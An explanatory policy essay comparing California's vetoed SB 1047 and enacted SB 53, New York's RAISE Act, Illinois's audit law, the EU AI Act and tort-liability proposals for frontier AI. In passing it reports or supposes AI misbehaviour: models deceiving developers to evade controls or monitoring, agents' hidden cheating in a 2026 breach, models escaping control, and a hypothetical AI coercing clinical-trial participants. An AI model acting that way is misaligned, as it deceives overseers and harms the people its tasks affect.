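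The August amendments limited the fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final bill also let the attorney general choose whether to sue. However, it allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without the February version's condition about harm or imminent risk. Calvin explained that California courts already require a threat of irreparable injury before they grant an injunction. So the attorney general could still have sued before any harm occurred and asked a judge to stop Tern's release until it ran the tests.

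This left the bill fairly weak against some violations. If Tern had failed to report a safety incident within 72 hours and the failure endangered nobody, a court would probably have ordered it to comply and perhaps to pay the state's legal costs. New York's disclosure law, which did pass, is tougher on this point because it lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own published framework whether or not anybody is hurt.

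The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury from the certificates developers had to sign. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so engineers would not have gone to prison for an honest mistake about a model's abilities, but the penalty had still caused some alarm.

### The votes

According to Tech Policy Press, the Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. The final bill gives the same dates, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also gives 48 votes in favour in the Assembly. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, probably an early count taken before some members had recorded their votes.

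The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one to nine, even though the bill had become milder in most respects. Opponents had lobbied hard over the summer and seem to have persuaded some senators. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had received enough votes in the Senate, but in the Assembly it was six short of the 54 needed.

### Who wanted it and who did not

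OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The first argument fits Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal licensing agency, but OpenAI was now opposing a state bill that required no licence, and Congress was not close to passing its own law. The second argument is stronger, because judges know how to apply reasonable care to drivers and doctors, but in 2024 they had almost no cases about what a careful AI developer does.

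Meta warned Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. Leaving the state might not have exempted a company, however, because the bill's duties applied to any developer that trained a covered model, wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the law, a company would probably have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its Californian offices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and thought they would duplicate federal work. They did overlap somewhat with President Biden's order, which already required developers to report to the government. But the order did not require a shutdown capability or forbid releasing a dangerous model.

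Anthropic moved from conditional to cautious support. Its first letter offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and many of the August changes followed its suggestions, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this and still found some parts concerning. Because the bill would have regulated Anthropic, its support made it harder for other companies to argue that nobody could comply.

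Some Democrats in Congress opposed their own party's bill. They wrote to Newsom on 15 August with "serious concerns", and four days later to the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas. In the second letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". This left Wiener little to negotiate over, because changing a penalty or a definition would not resolve an objection to the bill's basic design.

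Wiener gave up the new agency, the perjury penalty and most of the early fines. These concessions won over one large developer but few of the other prominent opponents. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the members of Congress who had opposed the bill continued to oppose it.

### The veto message, argument by argument

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, that regulation was premature and that it was a job for the federal government, and gave other reasons for the veto. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

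Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. A biology model that cost $5 million to train would indeed have been outside the bill, however dangerous it was. The Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. If the cost of training a model with a given level of ability halved every year, a model that cost $160 million in 2024 would cost $20 million in 2027, and a new developer could train an equally dangerous one without any duties under the bill.

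But the bill used a model's size only to decide which developers had to run tests. The test results then determined what precautions they needed. Wiener had explained in the spring that models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be larger than any trained so far, so nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities without testing. Newsom wanted the state to evaluate a system's actual risks, and the bill required developers of large models to evaluate those risks before release.

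A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument in the spring, complaining that small models could be riskier than large ones. The bill then also covered models that used less computing power but were expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations. The coalition complained that this test was too uncertain, and the Senate committee agreed that it lacked clarity. By June, Wiener had replaced it with simple compute and cost thresholds, and in September Newsom vetoed the bill for relying on compute and cost. The earlier test would have covered a cheaper general-purpose model, though it would still have missed a narrow biology model.

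**Newsom feared that the bill would give the public false confidence** that the technology was under control. Any partial safety law could have that effect, including the AI bills he had signed that month. When a bill covers too few models, it is usually better to sign it and cover the rest with another law than to veto it and leave them all uncovered.

**It ignores how people use a model.** Newsom complained, correctly, that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Those questions are useful for a model that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but much less useful for the harms in SB 1047. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant and it handles no sensitive data.

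**It regulates trivial uses.** Newsom said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is mostly misleading. Tern would have had to write one protocol and assess its model for critical harm, and a customer using the model to summarise emails would not have added to those duties. Newsom had a point in one unusual case. A company that trained a covered model and used it only to sort its own mail would still have had to meet all the requirements, because the bill covered any use beyond training and evaluation.

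Newsom objected that the bill would not keep up with AI and was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The starting compute threshold did rest more on caution than on evidence. It came from Biden's executive order, and Wiener explained that no existing model had reached it, not that models above it had proved dangerous. But the bill had several provisions for keeping up. Developers would have had to review their protocols every year and consider current industry practice and guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The state would have had to update the threshold annually, taking into account how much computing power had gone into models that had turned out to be hazardous.

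Newsom's demand for evidence is also hard to reconcile with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. Until one happens, evidence about the risk has to come from tests, forecasts and near misses. The bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

He also said the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the development of large models. By then the board mainly approved another agency's regulations and guidance. It could not inspect a company, stop a training run or fine anybody.

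Newsom did not object in his veto message to the shutdown duty, the standard of reasonable care or the rule on affiliated companies. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", both of which the bill contained. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a shutdown duty or a negligence rule was unacceptable in itself. His private reasons may have been different, and several of the companies that asked him to reject the bill were among the most important in his state.

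### The other side's reply

Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reported. Calvin had argued in August that the bill was light-touch and that the amendments addressed the concerns of industry, academics and open-source developers. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz answered the governor passage by passage. He thought most of the safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

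Mowshowitz's summary is fair to much of the bill, but it leaves out the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which made the bill more than a disclosure law. Tern could have published a safety policy and followed it faithfully, and still have broken the law by releasing such a model. Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li and other researchers for advice on what to do instead, and the following year Wiener's SB 53 kept the published safety policies but not the ban.

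## The disclosure laws that passed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois later enacted laws that share much of its wording. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but none sets a minimum standard for the plan.

### What California requires

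Most of SB 53's duties apply to large frontier developers. The law defines these by the same computation and revenue tests as the amended New York act. Tern, the imagined developer, would be one of them. It would have to publish two documents, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The first is a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. In it, Tern has to describe, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. Under the statute, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack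 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

The second is a transparency report, which Tern must publish by the day it releases a new model. Much of the report is routine information, such as the languages the model supports, but Tern also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It can put the report in a model card, the technical summary that many developers already publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

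Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, Tern sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names, but so few companies train frontier models that it may have to omit most of the interesting details to keep the companies anonymous.

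The incident rule is narrower than it sounds. If thieves steal Tern's weights, or Tern loses control of a model, the event counts only if it kills or injures somebody or leads to a full catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the model was trying to get round the developer's controls or monitoring and its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case under this definition. OpenAI might have had to report its agents' hidden cheating as deception, but a lawyer could argue that the cheating did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A law meant to warn the state about dangerous AI should cover such an incident more clearly.

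SB 53's whistleblower rules are stronger. Tern may not use a contract to stop a protected employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and it may not punish her for doing so. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If Tern fires a protected employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, Tern must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

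These protections cover only employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover an engineer who works on training speed and notices a danger. Older California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but under a disclosure statute, a company's conduct can be very dangerous and still legal.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A single maximum fine would be 0.05% of Tern's annual revenue.

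| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan that the developer must follow | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Kept in part |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%; only after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Much smaller, but easier to impose |
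| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None | Dropped |
| Reasonable care, and no unreasonably risky releases | Required | None | Dropped |

For Tern, with its $400 million computing bill, the maximum first fine falls from $40 million to $1 million. But like New York's law, SB 53 lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own safety plan even if nothing has gone wrong.

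### Half of the experts' advice

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar. The group published its final report in June 2025. Senator Wiener then rewrote SB 53, which already dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to carry out the group's recommendations. He added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports.

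That July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the report to make the bill stricter. According to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its amendments would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, which would have given the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the amendments would not have required them to have that ability.

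Neither provision survived. In September, a second analysis with the same title from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers had dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of internal models, and would instead give the state confidential summaries.

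The audits were the most serious loss, because California accepted the expert report's case for transparency without the independent verification that the report called necessary. The report had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding of the evidence about smoking. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes the passage in a paper arguing that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard.

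The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it in September. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He conceded elsewhere that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

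### New York signs a ban and then removes it

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It banned unreasonably risky releases and required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment. Their published protocols had to describe reasonable protections, so the attorney general could have challenged a developer for having an inadequate plan as well as for failing to follow it.

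The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for development and testing. Tern therefore could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in its own business. But harm from a criminal's misuse of the model counted against Tern only if Tern's conduct was a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable and probable result of that conduct, and a better design or better security could reasonably have prevented it.

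Governor Hochul asked for the ban's removal. In December she sent lawmakers a marked-up copy of the bill that replaced the entire text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. After a stalemate, legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut, City & State New York (2025) reported.

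| Provision | Passed in June and signed on 19 December 2025 | Hochul's December proposal | Amendment signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Yes, if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | No | No |
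| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law that Hochul signed on 19 December was therefore the legislature's own text, which still contained the ban. The March amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, postpones the original law to 1 January 2027 and repeals its provisions on the same day, so the ban, which was in force for about a week in March, cannot take effect again.

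Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Lapowsky reported that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. A political fund financed by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, publicly urged the state not to give in to "Big Tech and VC bullies".

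The lobbying makes industry pressure a likely explanation, but not a proven one. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's anonymous sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. President Trump was promising an order that week to replace state AI rules with "One Rulebook", and Hochul may have thought a law matching California's would be easier to defend.

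Some accounts exaggerate what the amendment removed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists annual audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions removed, but the text the legislature passed had neither. According to CSIS, an initial version included an audit requirement, which met fierce opposition.

The amended New York law and California's initially require mostly the same things of developers, and the San Francisco Public Press called them nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect. But New York's law could become more demanding without another vote, because it created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The New York office probably could not use its power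 to bring back the ban.

### Illinois sends in auditors

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the same maximum fines as New York's law.

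From 2028, the Illinois law will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. No other state requires such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose Tern promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to attack computer networks, but skips the test to meet a deadline. In California, the attorney general would probably find out only from a whistleblower or a journalist. In Illinois, an auditor would ask for the test records, and Tern would have to admit that they do not exist or forge them.

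Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the safety audits check only whether a developer has complied with its own framework. A developer can therefore pass by carefully following a poor framework. The developer also hires its own auditor, a weakness shared by the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill. Companies will need competent auditors two years earlier than California's Assembly committee had thought realistic.

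Audits have support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill that would require audits. SB 1047 also had a shutdown requirement, but CSIS found none in the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills.

### Europe requires mitigation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is stricter than any of these state laws. Developers of general-purpose models usually have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic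 risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The two laws differ most on mitigation. California requires Tern to describe its approach to mitigation and follow it, while the EU requires Tern to reduce the risk regardless of what it wrote in its plan. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, so Tern could owe up to $60 million. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

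The Act also covers more models and more kinds of harm. CSIS points out that the EU can designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk, and that its rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American bills leave out.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a framework much like the one in SB 53, but they also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This promise is close to the conditional halt in the 2024 Seoul commitments, but it is overseen by a regulator. The company still makes the first judgement, and neither the Act nor the code requires it to get a licence before releasing a model. Illinois is arguably stricter on outside checks because, according to CSIS, the Act itself does not require third-party evaluations.

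### A weak plan, faithfully followed

The American laws can require a company to write a plan, publish it, follow it, tell the truth about it and report certain accidents, but they cannot require the plan to be good. The Illinois law can also require the company to let an auditor check its compliance.

Suppose Tern commits in its framework to have two employees spend two days checking whether a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen. If it can, a vice-president will consider adding safeguards. Tern covers the other required topics just as briefly and publishes the framework on its website. In February, the employees find that the model is very helpful to an amateur. The vice-president considers safeguards for an afternoon and decides against them because they would annoy customers. On 1 March, Tern releases the model with an accurate summary of the test.

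Tern has probably complied with SB 53, because it wrote a framework, followed it and described the results honestly. New York's version requires a description "in detail", so the state's attorney general might argue that the document is too short, but Tern could fix that by describing its two-day test at greater length. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the test took place and that the vice-president considered the result.

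A more careful rival might promise ten tests, including three by an outside laboratory, and run only nine. It would then have broken its own framework and could owe California $1 million, while Tern would owe nothing.

Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have argued in court that releasing Tern's model created an unreasonable risk, and a judge might have blocked the release. The amended laws give the state no grounds to sue, even though Tern says on its website that the model helps people make pathogens.

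Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they matter. The group also argues that a company that finds a serious risk in a model already on sale has no statutory duty to reduce it, and that a company can drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. All three points are correct, though a company whose framework promises to reduce a risk must keep that promise until it changes the framework.

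Supporters of disclosure reply that a published plan creates evidence and, over time, standards. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53's findings that the leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Once every large developer has to cover the same topics, outsiders can compare their plans. If four companies use outside laboratories to test for biological risks and Tern uses two employees, customers, insurers and journalists can see the difference, and lawmakers can require the better practice. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology called transparency "a baseline for any form of oversight" in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, though he also described these laws as a starting point.

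Courts could also use the evidence. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave existing remedies in place, so if somebody uses Tern's model to make a pathogen, the victims' families can still sue for negligence. Tern's own report would show that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Other companies' frameworks would help show what a reasonably careful developer does. Tern's lawyers would presumably notice this before the company publishes the report, and might well persuade the vice-president to spend more time on the problem.

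But they might also suggest that Tern take the easier course and stop testing for pathogens, since SB 53 does not require any particular test. Tern would then have no embarrassing results to report. Its framework would look thin, but a jury would no longer have a document proving that Tern knew about the risk.

The supporters' reply is strongest for harms small enough to learn from. If a few companies have minor accidents, regulators can compare their plans, see which safeguards failed and raise the standard. After a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, regulators could do the same, but too late for the victims. Disclosure can still help beforehand if an alarming test result becomes public and somebody persuades the company to wait, but these laws leave the company free to refuse. Illinois's audits make the published evidence more trustworthy, but they don't require the company to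 act on it.

### Washington tries to displace the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans had put into President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The margin understates support for the idea, because nearly all of its supporters had given up on it by then. The vote left states free to pass their own AI laws. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and Wiener published his expanded version of SB 53 about a week later.

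The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, released that same month, recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI-related money, according to CSIS. The plan also proposed that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state rules interfered with the commission's work. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible funding restrictions for states with "onerous" ones. The following March, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

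An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until a court or Congress acts, companies still have to obey the state law, as Cooley advised its clients. The threat of losing federal money may influence a governor sooner than a lawsuit does.

The usual argument for pre-emption, that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules, is good in general but fairly weak against these three laws, because they share so much of their text. Tern could write one framework for all three states and report every incident within New York's 72 hours, which would also satisfy California's longer deadline. California and New York also allow their agencies to accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. California and Illinois have applied the same argument to their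 own cities. SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025, and the Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state.

Pre-emption matters more for what the states might do next. Lapowsky reports that some people have suggested SB 53 as the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that Congress can take years to update a law, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could fix its own mistakes. The group wants any federal version to include outside verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. If Congress instead copied SB 53 unchanged and overrode the state laws, Tern would have only one deadline to remember, but Illinois could lose its audit requirement before any audits took place.

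## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The disclosure laws leave victims of AI accidents to sue under ordinary law, usually for negligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed strict liability for frontier AI instead, along with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. Gabriel Weil teaches law at Touro University and regularly advises legislators, according to Harvard College (2026).

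### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, if a company blasts rock with dynamite and the debris hits you, or your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, they have to compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions. Courts call such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

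Weil thinks courts could put the training and release of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems in this category. The breaches of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. They show that frontier models can do serious damage outside the laboratory, but some began with badly configured tests, so more care might have prevented those breaches.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives two legal reasons for doubt. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. And under the latest version of the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law (the law of civil injuries), an activity in common usage cannot count as abnormally dangerous. As more companies train dangerous models, victims will therefore find it harder to argue that the activity is abnormal, even though the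 total danger will be greater. A legislature could avoid both problems by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

Weil's case also depends on negligence law being too weak. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that "don't build the model" does not count as one under current law. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the victim may be unable to identify such a precaution.

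Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, disputes this. A drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks a court could find a developer negligent for releasing a model on the same grounds. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have prevented its model's misbehaviour. He would instead help victims by letting a jury infer negligence from the malfunction itself, for example when a model steals money without being instructed to.

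Ramakrishnan probably has the better argument about what courts would do. But his solution still depends on judges developing the law one case at a time, which could take longer than AI companies take to build much more dangerous models. It is harder to answer Weil's other argument, that negligence law requires companies only to follow established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for inventing better ones.

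### The $200 million safeguard

Suppose that Tern, the imagined developer, is worth $50 billion, and that its next release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $500 million. A $200 million safeguard would eliminate the risk, so it is worth buying from society's point of view.

Under strict liability, Tern would owe the whole $500 billion, but it can't pay more than the $50 billion it has. Its expected cost is 1/1,000 of that, or $50 million. If Tern cares only about money, it will not spend $200 million to save $50 million. Its incentive would be even weaker in practice, because a catastrophe would destroy much of Tern's value before the victims could collect it.

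Only a developer worth at least $200 billion would have a financial reason to pay for the safeguard. Google and Meta are worth far more than that, so strict liability would influence them more than it would a smaller company building an equally dangerous model.

A negligence rule usually lowers the incentive further. If the victims had a 40% chance of proving that Tern was careless, its expected cost would fall from $50 million to $20 million.

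Ramakrishnan explains an important exception. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $30 million and cannot prevent the accident, but would reduce the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion. Under strict liability, Tern would lose everything either way, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Under negligence, the safeguard might persuade a jury that Tern had been careful. If it turned certain defeat into certain victory, Tern would spend $30 million to save $50 million. No company could be that sure of a jury, but even a moderate improvement in its chances would be worth something. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, unlike strict liability, a company's lawyers could tell its managers that following good practice might save the company from bankruptcy.

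So strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe, while negligence may give them a stronger reason to limit its size.

### Making the developer pay earlier

Weil's other two proposals are meant for cases where a developer cannot pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests that legislatures require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. If Tern had to buy $150 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, a fair premium would be $150 million. Its total expected cost would be $200 million, and the safeguard would just about pay for itself. An insurer might also refuse to cover the release until Tern bought the safeguard.

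The policy would be hard to buy, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium and few could survive a claim of $150 billion. Under Weil's plan, Tern could not deploy the model unless it found affordable insurance or persuaded investors to put up enough money instead. Insurers would in effect be deciding on licences, and Weil admits that his plan is partly regulation.

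Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear operators buy insurance but limited their liability, leaving the public to bear the largest losses. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses the nuclear case to argue that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct money towards modelling risks and designing safer systems, though they cannot replace regulation. Weil opposes copying the limit on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A $10 billion limit would cut Tern's expected cost to $10 million.

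His most original proposal is to make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe after a smaller accident reveals that risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The victims would split that $2 billion as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

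Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the victim's punitive award. N is the expected harm from disasters too large for the company to pay for. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm from accidents that the company could pay for. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average injury. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

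The clinical trial example ignores the chance that the smaller accident never happens. If that accident had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a $2 billion award would have an expected cost of $200 million. The formula accounts for this chance as long as CT is an expected amount. Suppose the flaw in Tern's model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident, so that CT is $1 million, and that the last fraction is 1. Ordinary damages would make Tern bear $50 million of the catastrophic risk, leaving N at $450 million. The punitive award after the smaller accident would be $4.5 billion, which Tern could pay. Its expected cost would be $450 million, more than enough to justify the $200 million safeguard.

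But if the smaller accident were much less likely than 1 in 100, the award would be more than Tern is worth. Weil accepts that his plan works badly when a smaller accident is unlikely to come before a catastrophe. He also worries that companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The last fraction in the formula is supposed to discourage this, but a jury would have to estimate that fraction.

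The legal obstacles are at least as serious. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. The multiple is 200 in the clinical trial and 450 in Tern's case. The award would also depend heavily on the jury's guess at the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, Tern would owe about a tenth as much. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair answer to people who prefer licensing, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable.

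### Misuse, causation and open models

Many of the catastrophes people fear involve a criminal who uses the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A fully general strict liability rule would make the developer pay for the theft, which he thinks hardly any court would accept. It would also encourage developers to remove useful abilities, because they would pay for every misuse but receive only part of the benefit from good uses.

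Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits and still make companies pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for Tern as a whole would not change how its model responds to a particular question. If a student asks for code that a criminal could also use, Tern still reduces its risk by refusing. This is a strong objection to strict liability for all injuries, but a weaker one if the rule covers only catastrophes, because hardly any student's request could lead to one.

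Limiting strict liability to dangerous abilities is also difficult, because the law must define which abilities count. Ramakrishnan asks whether finding weaknesses in complicated software is abnormally dangerous, or whether only carrying out a whole attack on a power grid is. A legislature can avoid some of this difficulty by basing liability on how much harm occurred, which is usually easier to measure than how dangerous an ability was.

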